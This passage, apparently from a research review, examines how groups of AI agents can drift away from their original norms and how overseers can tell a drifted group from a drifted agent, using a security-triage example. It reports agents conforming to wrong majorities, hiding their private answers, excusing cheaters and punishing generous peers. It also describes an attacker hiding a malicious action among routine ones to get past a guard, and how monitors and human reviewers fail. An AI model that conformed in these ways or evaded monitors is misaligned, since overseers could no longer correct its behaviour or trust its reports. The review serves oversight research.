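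In a follow-up with four models, software replaced every member's public answer with the majority's, and the benefit of discussion nearly disappeared. Publishing each member's private answer instead helped only GPT-4o mini, because the other three models were already giving the same answers in public as in private. The measured withholding rate includes cases where an agent changed its private answer in the same round, so not all of it is deliberate.

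Turning off or minimising step-by-step reasoning increased the benefit of discussion in all six models tested. With reasoning on, the models were generally quicker to adopt the majority's answer privately, and they mainly shared evidence for their own choice. This seems to conflict with Soffer and colleagues' finding that reasoning roughly halved conformity, but differences between the tasks may explain it. Soffer and colleagues' models could work out the answer alone, whereas most members of the hiring panel had evidence that pointed to the wrong candidate, so even perfect reasoning would have misled them.

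Teams also recovered from a wrong majority more often than the formula predicted. They did so when private clues reached the shared list of evidence, which the formula doesn't account for. An agent that disagrees with the rest of its triage group might therefore achieve more by showing the others an alert that turned out to be dangerous than by repeating its vote.

### Do language models punish the most generous member?

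Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, had AI agents play the common-pot game, including its punishment stage, under the rules Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter had used with people. All the agents were Qwen 2.5 models, in six sizes.

The table shows how much more punishment a player received for each extra token it contributed. A positive number means generous players were punished more.

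| Model size (billions of parameters) | All rounds | First round only |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| 1.5 | 0.62 | 1.41 |
| 3 | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| 7 | 0.54 | −0.54 |
| 14 | 0.41 | 1.04 |
| 32 | −0.25 | −0.30 |

At three of the six model sizes, agents punished higher contributors more. The largest model punished low contributors more, which can support cooperation. However, the option to punish did not raise final-round contributions at any size, and lowered them by up to 2.3 tokens.

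Some human players seemed to punish generous members out of revenge, but these agents did not. The punishment they received in one round was almost unrelated to the punishment they gave in the next. Teo suggests that they targeted the most conspicuous contributor from the start. The first-round figures support this for the 1.5- and 14-billion-parameter models but not for the 7-billion-parameter model, which showed the opposite pattern.

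Teo treats the result as a secondary observation that needs replication, which seems right. The pattern changed substantially with the word used for the punishment, and the study covers only one family of fairly old models. Contributions also generally held steady or rose in the games without punishment, so the agents were not enforcing a drift towards stinginess.

### Do agents' sanctions follow the group?

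In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) examined where agents get their standards for treating each other. Agents in two arbitrarily named groups shared points for ten rounds. Each agent then divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other, and could keep some for itself. Chen ran the experiments on fifteen OpenAI models and repeated the main tests on three Claude models.

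Chen replaced the real history with invented ones to control what the agents had seen. Agents barely favoured their own group after a history of even splits. When the history showed their own group favouring the other one, all fifteen OpenAI models did the same.

GPT-6 Astra split the points evenly in 590 of 592 replies after live games. But after reading a history in which each group favoured itself, it gave its own group 5.6 more points than the other. The gap was 5.0 points when the history contained only other agents' behaviour and 0.2 when it contained only Astra's own, so Astra's fairness in the live games depended on the fair behaviour around it. Claude Opus 5.5's gap was only 0.8 points after the same kind of history.

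Some models also punished cheating less when their group excused it. When a scripted event showed a member of their own group cheating, 96–100% of agents on fourteen of the fifteen OpenAI models gave up a point to publicly disavow the cheater. When the rest of the group excused the cheating, the share fell to 44% for GPT-4.1, 42% for GPT-4o and 8% for o3. This is direct evidence that a group's attitude can change what its members will punish. But here the group made agents more lenient towards a wrongdoer, and Chen did not test whether it could also turn them against a member that had done nothing wrong.

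Chen did script five rounds in which two members of an agent's own group targeted it while the others went along. The persecution was not the agents' own idea, so the results only indicate how a holdout and its peers might react:

- **Leaving:** When a third group was available, 92–100% of targeted agents on fourteen models paid three of their ten points to leave.
- **Withdrawing:** On thirteen models, targeted agents kept eight or nine of their ten points instead of sharing them.
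- **Watching:** Agents that saw a peer being targeted reported less attachment to the group, by about half as much as the victim.

The victim's attachment recovered more when the rest of the group publicly reprimanded the persecutors than it did after an apology. A holdout in a drifted group could hardly expect such a reprimand, because the rest of the group would share the persecutors' standard.

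Other results are more favourable to holdouts. When an individual's behaviour conflicted with its group's, the eleven stronger OpenAI models judged the individual by its own record, giving more to an outsider who had been generous to them than to a stingy member of their own group. Only the four smallest models sided with the group. Agents also did not punish members that left for another group. A holdout with a good personal record might therefore keep the trust of capable peers, if they still regard its behaviour as good.

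### False accusations that mostly failed

Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* that agents can use gossip to support a good norm. In one of their games, an agent could pay to help a partner it would never meet again. The partner then posted a public comment on what the agent had done. Six of the eight models tested never helped anyone without the comments, but with them the models helped between 60% and 100% of the time.

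The researchers then added two agents that never helped, praised each other and falsely criticised everyone else. With most models, the ordinary agents still ended up better off than the attackers. The more capable ordinary agents compared the comments with their own experience, discounted the false criticism and became less willing to help the attackers.

False reports did far more damage in Ye and Steinhardt's simplest reporting system, where a single one was enough to remove an agent, than among Zhu and colleagues' agents, who each decided for themselves how to treat the accused.

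The defence is less promising against drift, however. The attackers were a small minority, whereas the two triage holdouts face eighteen agents that agree with each other. The eighteen could truthfully report that the two keep escalating alerts that everyone else closes. Comparing reports with experience exposes false ones, but this report would pass the check, which would not reveal that the group's standard for closing alerts had changed.

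### How much of the sequence do these experiments cover?

Each experiment covers part of the failure, and several cover only a weak version of that part.

| Experiment | Does the group's norm shift? | Does the standard for correction follow? | Does correction land on members that were right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety panels | No | Verdicts shift after one message | Correct votes lose, but the panel judges content |
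| Puzzle debates | No | Not tested | A wrong majority can outvote a correct member |
| Hiring panels | No | Not tested | Some members that are right keep quiet |
| Common-pot game | No | Not tested | Yes, at three of six model sizes |
| Point-sharing groups | Yes, after invented histories | Yes, when some models excuse a cheater | Only when the researcher scripts it |
| Public comments | No | Not tested | Mostly not, despite false accusations |

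The longer-running cases do not supply the missing evidence. In Emergence World, nobody acted on the classifier's mistaken flags, and the agent that humans banned from the AI Village had misbehaved.

Chen's experiments come closest to connecting the links, because some of the same models both copied the behaviour in an invented history and relaxed their sanctions when the group did. A full test could use a similar set-up. Researchers would let the norm shift during live play, instruct one agent to keep to the original norm, and let the others choose whom to sanction. They would also need a comparison group that had not drifted, with one agent instructed to behave badly. If both groups punished the differing agent equally often, the agents would be reacting to difference alone, and their sanctions would not show whether the agent or the group had departed from the original norm.

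## How can an overseer tell a drifted group from a drifted agent?

When two agents disagree with eighteen others, an overseer can infer that some of them have drifted, but not which ones. The overseer has to compare both sides with something that did not drift with the group, such as an old copy of the agents or a set of cases that people have already judged. Several such checks have worked in experiments, but each has weaknesses that other checks have to make up for.

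### How likely is it that a flagged agent is right?

The answer depends heavily on how often whole groups drift. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the triage group has drifted, in which case the monitor flags the two holdouts and nobody else. Otherwise, each of the twenty agents has a 2% chance of being faulty, and the monitor flags exactly the faulty ones. The average numbers of flagged agents per group are:

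- aligned agents: 0.05 × 2 = 0.10
- faulty agents: 0.95 × 20 × 0.02 = 0.38

About 21% of flagged agents (0.10 out of 0.48) are therefore aligned. If the chance of group drift is 25%, the flagged agents comprise 0.50 aligned and 0.30 drifted, so about 62% are aligned. More than half of flagged agents are aligned when the chance of group drift is above one in six.

These inputs are illustrative, because the long-running studies of agent groups report no rate for group drift. The calculation also assumes that a drifted group always has two holdouts, that faults are independent and that the monitor makes no random mistakes. If the monitor also flagged 1% of the healthy agents in groups that had not drifted, the first figure would rise from 21% to 43%.

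The number of flags also helps an overseer tell the two cases apart. In a group that has not drifted, exactly two agents will be faulty about 5% of the time. That is almost the same as the assumed chance of drift, so when a company sees exactly two flags, the odds that the group has drifted are roughly even. A shared cause, such as a bad update that reached only those two agents, would make faulty pairs more common and lower these odds.

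### Comparing agents with their former selves

Comparing each triage agent with its own record from the day the company approved it would show that eighteen have changed and two have not. An agent's recent record is a less reliable baseline because it shifts as the agent drifts. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) measures how much each agent's answer changes from one round to the next, and notes that small changes can mean the group is converging on a shared wrong belief.

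An old record can also mislead, because the alerts may have changed as well as the agents. To avoid this, the company can save an agent's model, instructions and memory when it approves the agent, then later give the same new alerts to the saved copy and the current agent. If their decisions differ consistently, the agent has changed. Running the saved model with the current memory would show whether the memory is responsible.

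Language models give varied answers even when nothing has changed. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) found settings in which every repeated run produced a different output. The company should compare decisions rather than wording, and use enough alerts to distinguish drift from this ordinary variation. Suppose an agent's escalation rate has fallen from 95% to 80%, while its copy still escalates 95% of alerts. If the two sets of decisions are treated as independent, the difference is about 1.5 standard errors with 20 alerts and 3.3 with 100.

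*Recursive Governance* (2026) describes a simulation that scored each agent's drift independently of the other agents. All seven agents with artificially added drift scored between 3.3 and 8.3 times the alarm threshold, while validated agents scored about 0.6 to 0.9 times the threshold. The added drift was large, so this is weak evidence about slow changes. The result also depended on how the threshold was calibrated, since one of the seven had received only a mild warning when the threshold was more than twice as high.

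Some evidence suggests that comparing agents with a reference can give an early warning. *Drift No More* (2026) scored 200 conversations among ten agents on how closely the models' internal activity matched the task, the agent's role and the group's shared state. Agents sometimes strayed from their task or role, or relied on outdated information, and 87% of these failures came within two turns of the score falling below a threshold. However, the shared state is a poor reference for norm drift, because a drifting group changes it.

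Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, give a theoretical reason to keep a reference outside the group. If agents learn only from each other's output, each generation depends on the original standard only through the generation before it. A theorem called the data processing inequality then applies:

I(standard; next generation) ≤ I(standard; current generation)

Here *I* measures how much information the agents carry about the standard. The group can lose this information but cannot create more. While the two holdouts remain, the triage group contains the old standard. After an engineer retrains them, the company may need an outside source to restore the standard.

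The inequality also allows the information to stay constant, so it does not prove the paper's stronger claim that safety must decline. To support that claim, Wang and colleagues argue that agents learning from a limited sample get no reminder of the cases it leaves out. In their experiment, one closed system retrained its model for twenty rounds, and the harmfulness of its responses to jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards) rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a five-point scale. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) reports other examples of declining safety, but describes it as an open question whether agents can preserve a safety property without human input.

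Wang and colleagues suggest checking agents against the original model every few rounds and rolling them back to the last verified version if they have moved too far from it. A full rollback would discard anything useful they had learned. Re-running agents also costs money, and *DriftGuard* (2026) describes it as a prohibitively expensive way to find out which of an agent's memories caused a change while the agent is operating. Checking a sample of alerts each month would be much cheaper.

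A frozen copy also keeps its original faults. If all twenty agents misjudged a certain kind of phishing alert on the day of approval, they would still match their copies. A different company's model might catch the mistake, but its errors are not fully independent of theirs. Reid and colleagues cite an evaluation of more than 350 language models in which two models gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time when both were wrong.

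### Reference cases that people have scored

A set of reference cases can reveal faults that were there from the start. The company might collect 200 past alerts, have analysts establish the right decision for each, and regularly slip some of them into every agent's queue. The table shows how the results would differ from those of the other comparisons.

| What happened | Comparison with peers | Comparison with frozen copies | Reference cases |
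|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents went wrong | Flags the two | Flags the two | The two fail |
| Eighteen agents drifted | Flags the two holdouts | Flags the eighteen | The eighteen fail |
| All twenty had the same fault from the start | Flags nobody | Flags nobody | All twenty fail |
| The company changed its policy and eighteen agents followed | Flags the two that did not | Flags the eighteen | The eighteen fail until people update the cases |

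The same method can test the monitor. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) studies a common arrangement in which a language model, the judge, scores an AI product's work. If the scores fall, either the product has got worse or the judge has become stricter. To tell which, Li has the judge regularly re-score a fixed set of items that people have already scored. Changes in the product cannot affect those items, so if the judge's scores move away from the human ones, the judge has changed.

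Li tested this on simulated streams of 1,200 items, with a change after the first 300. In one test, the judge received stricter scoring instructions. When the method re-scored one of 200 reference items after every five ordinary items, it correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs on one dataset and all 120 on another. This setup cost about two-thirds as much as having the expensive judge score everything.

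A small reference set did much worse. With 50 items, re-scored a quarter as often, the method wrongly attributed an artificial change in the judge to the product in 48 of 60 runs on the first dataset and 58 of 60 on the second. The main alarm went off before the reference items had produced enough evidence, so the system gave a confident wrong answer. Frequent checking can also cause false alarms. An ordinary statistical test, repeated after each new observation without correction, raised an alarm in 75% of streams where nothing had changed. Li's test accumulates evidence so that the total chance of a false alarm stays limited, however often someone checks.

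If the judge and the product both change, Li's rule reports only the judge's change, because a changed judge makes the alarm for the product unreliable. In the triage group, the agents and the monitor's baseline have moved together, so the company would still have to test the agents after repairing the monitor.

### When the reference is wrong or out of date

Li's method assumes that the human scores remain valid, and the last row of the table shows a case where they don't. If the eighteen agents have stopped escalating alerts that a patch made harmless, automatically retraining every agent that fails the reference cases would undo a good change.

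The answer to a reference case can also be debatable. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had language models play three reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one focused on compliance, and classify 125 actions by a coding agent. Their agreement was only moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The pragmatic reviewer considered 87 actions safe, and the cautious one only 45. Human reviewers might agree more or less than the models did. A company could still have several analysts score each case and give the most weight to cases on which they agree.

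Updating the reference cases brings a different risk, which is that the new cases may reflect the agents' own judgement. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes how this happens over months when agents that write code also add to the tests and documentation that people later use to judge them. The triage company would have the same problem if it refreshed its cases from recently closed tickets, because the eighteen drifted agents closed most of them.

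Frozen copies and reference cases work better together, with people deciding what to do when these checks disagree with the agents. The copies show which agents have changed, and failed reference cases show where the change matters. Analysts then re-score the disputed cases without seeing any agent's answer. If they endorse the new behaviour, the company updates the standard and records why; if not, it corrects the eighteen agents. As with NASA's independent technical authority, the people who approve a change should not benefit from faster work. This process somewhat delays good changes and regularly takes up analysts' time.

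### Asking agents before they see each other's answers

An overseer can also collect each agent's decision before that agent sees the others' decisions. Reid and colleagues recommend this "blind voting", along with varying the order in which agents contribute, to keep agents from anchoring on the first answer.

Blind answers can help diagnose drift as well as prevent conformity. Suppose most of the eighteen agents escalate an alert when asked alone but close it when they can see the others' decisions. The group's behaviour no longer matches its members' own judgement, and reducing their influence on each other may be enough to correct the behaviour. If they close the alert either way, the new standard has probably become part of their notes, habits or models.

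The agents would have to answer without their shared notes too, since the notes contain the group's past decisions. But the notes also contain useful facts, such as which servers the company has retired, so an agent without them may make different mistakes. Answers given alone also predict behaviour in a group imperfectly, as Magistrali and Shani found.

Collecting blind answers takes little extra work if the agents would have answered anyway, and they can still discuss the question afterward. Recording these first answers lets an overseer see later whether a holdout persuaded the others or gave in. Letting agents read each other's reasons is less dependable, since it weakened the influence of committed agents but may also have made the groups more lenient.

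### Learning when to overrule a majority

A system could try to recognise when the minority in a disagreement is right. In *Minority Sentinel*, He, Qiao and colleagues (2026) had three models from different companies answer 1,754 questions from six benchmarks. Each model first answered independently, then debated the others for two rounds. The debates ended in a two-to-one split on 686 questions, and the minority was right on 175 of them (25.5%).

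The researchers trained a small classifier to decide when to overrule the majority. It used 22 features of each debate, such as whether the minority kept its position and whether it introduced new arguments. The classifier was not a language model, although GPT-4o supplied eight of the features.

| Method | Right to overrule | Wrong to overrule | Effect on overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always side with the minority | 175 | 511 | −19.2 points |
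| GPT-4o reads the debate and decides | 70 | 94 | −1.4 points |
| Minority Sentinel | 39 | 9 | +1.7 points |

The classifier helped because it intervened rarely, but it left 136 correct minorities outvoted. The gain is probably somewhat overstated, because He and colleagues chose a separate cutoff for each benchmark using the same answers they then used to score the system. The best single cutoff for all six benchmarks gave a gain of 1.1 points.

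The method would probably do worse in a drifted group. Its three most important features count how often agents endorsed each side's reasoning. Two holdouts facing eighteen drifted agents would get few endorsements, so these features would favour the majority. The classifier also has to be trained on past disagreements with known answers, which the triage company could get only from investigated alerts. The system did best on school-level maths problems, where it made eleven correct interventions and no wrong ones.

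However, the triage company can act without deciding who is right. If there is a 25.5% chance that the minority is right about an alert, it is worth sending the alert to an analyst as long as missing a real danger is at least three times as bad as an unnecessary review. Most security teams would probably agree that it is. But the 25.5% figure comes from a benchmark and may not apply to alerts, and escalating every disagreement would add to the analysts' workload.

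### Watching the group as a whole

Some monitors look for harmful norms across a whole network instead of for unusual individuals. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked Multi-Agent Systems* (Alqithami, 2025) describes one that logs agents' actions, maps their interactions, and looks for tightly connected clusters and unusual changes in behaviour or rewards. It can then adjust one agent's incentives or change the rules for everyone.

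Alqithami tested the system on simulated agents that shared a limited resource, and reports that it prevented harmful collusion or hoarding in over 90% of configurations. The detailed results are uneven, and in one configuration with fifty agents, the average reward was 240 with a rule that redistributed resources and only 4 without it. The published table compares different settings of the system, not groups with and without it, so it does not show how much the detection helped. The system judges behaviour partly against historical baselines and adapts its thresholds, so it too could miss slow drift.

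A more robust check is to measure outcomes. Each month, the triage company could have analysts investigate a random sample of the alerts that agents closed. If 1% of closed alerts were dangerous, a sample of 200 would have an 87% chance of including at least one. If only 0.1% were dangerous, the chance would be 18%, so finding one would be suggestive but not conclusive. This check is slow and takes skilled work, but the agents' opinions do not affect the result.

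A group-level check can help an overseer interpret the monitor's flags, though it cannot identify which agents have drifted. Suppose the check raises an alarm for 80% of drifted groups and 5% of others, and its errors are unrelated to the monitor's. If the initial chance of drift is 5%, an alarm raises it to 46%, and the share of flagged agents that are aligned rises from 21% to 81%. If there is no alarm, that share falls to 5%.

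### A safety lead and a written specification

A group may also behave badly because nobody in it is responsible for the overall result. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of Claude agents with a single agent running on the same model. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but the data made it impossible to do both.

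The ordinary team had a manager and eight coders, each responsible for one part of the program. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams' programs than for single agents' programs. With the older Opus 4.1, the gap was about 5 points. On a second task, recommending news articles, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points, so a model's gap on one task poorly predicted its gap on the other.

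The researchers then tried to improve the teams. The table gives the average gain in the share of sepsis cases caught. The last column shows how much of that gain three behaviours could account for: testing the finished program, noticing that it would harm patients and trying to fix it.

| Arrangement | Gain over the ordinary team | Share linked to the three behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 points | 84% |
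| Team with a group chat | 13 points, not statistically significant | 74% |
| Team with a written safety specification | 15 points | 6% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 points | 76% |
| Team with a lead and a specification | 32 points | 62% |

The safety lead was a coder who was responsible for the whole system and allowed to change any part of it. This worked better than making every coder responsible or telling coders to report problems to the manager. Peer review did not reliably help either, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The specification seems to have worked differently, by making each coder more cautious.

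The three behaviours explained less of the gap on the news task. A language model identified these behaviours from transcripts after being told how each run turned out, which could have influenced its judgement. These teams worked on a single project, so the experiments show how to prevent a gap between a team and a lone agent but don't show how to correct a norm that has drifted for weeks.

A specification would give every agent in the triage group a fixed reference, and a safety lead with some authority might resist the drift. But a lead that reads the same notes as the others could drift with them, and its authority would make the problem worse. The company could regularly restart the lead from its approved version, keep it out of the shared memory and include it in the reference tests.

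### Protecting holdouts without protecting saboteurs

Any rule that makes it harder to remove a dissenting agent also protects agents that are faulty or hostile. Under the first set of assumptions in the base-rate calculation, 79% of flagged agents are faulty, and leaving them alone until someone investigates could be dangerous. An overseer also can't rely on how a dissenter argues. In six of He and colleagues' nine wrong interventions, the mistaken minority behaved much like a correct one, for example by holding its position, offering apparently independent arguments or sounding confident.

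A company can let a flagged agent keep sending alerts to a human while barring it from closing alerts or changing any systems. If the agent is a holdout against the group's drift, this restriction does little damage, because the agent stands out for escalating alerts and can still do so. If the agent was flagged for closing too many alerts, the restriction stops the harm while somebody investigates.

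A hostile agent could abuse even a right to escalate by flooding analysts with harmless alerts. Turan simulated an attacker that hid one malicious action among routine ones. When the guard sent 88% of routine actions to a human, the attack succeeded 40% of the time with 50 routine actions. When the guard sent only 26%, the attack always failed until there were about 100. The company could therefore limit how many alerts a flagged agent may escalate each day and check a random sample of the rest.

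Reference cases help separate holdouts from faulty agents, but a hostile agent that recognised them could behave well only on those. Hiding them among ordinary alerts makes them harder to recognise. Investigating some of the agent's other tickets would provide a further check, although neither method is certain to expose a careful saboteur.

### Human review before a correction

As a last safeguard, a person should review the evidence before anyone retrains, resets or removes an agent. The reviewer should see tickets from both sides of the disagreement, without labels showing which agent the monitor flagged. It also helps to judge each alert before reading the agent's explanation. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* warns that a reviewer who reads the explanation first may only confirm what the agent intended to do.

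Reviewers' standards can drift too. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents, covering 11,429 reviews over seven months. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Reviewers also wrote 22% fewer comments per review in the last tenth of their reviews than in the first tenth. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general.

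The approval rate may have risen because the agents' code improved, which would be reasonable, but Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of the code's quality. They think habit is the more likely explanation, because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut back most on comments. They suggest rotating reviewers and taking a second look when someone approves a long run of changes. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds that a reviewer should not benefit from approving the work, and that falling review times with a steady approval rate can be a warning sign.

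Sending more actions to a human reviewer can make a system less safe. Turan modelled a reviewer who became less reliable after 25 decisions. When the system sent every action to this reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when it sent only the riskiest 64% of actions. The result follows from the assumed fatigue and has not been tested on people, but it supports saving human attention for decisions that matter. Corrections are good candidates for human review because they are rare. In the base-rate example, reviewing every flagged agent would take about one review for every two groups, far less work than reviewing every alert.

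Reid and colleagues recommend testing reviewers by secretly adding cases with known answers to their queue. The triage company could use some of its reference alerts for this, and compare what reviewers catch at their normal workload with what they catch when they have ample time. But if the people reviewing the corrections also scored the reference alerts, they could make the same mistake in both jobs. Some of the known answers should therefore come from full investigations that established whether an alert was dangerous.
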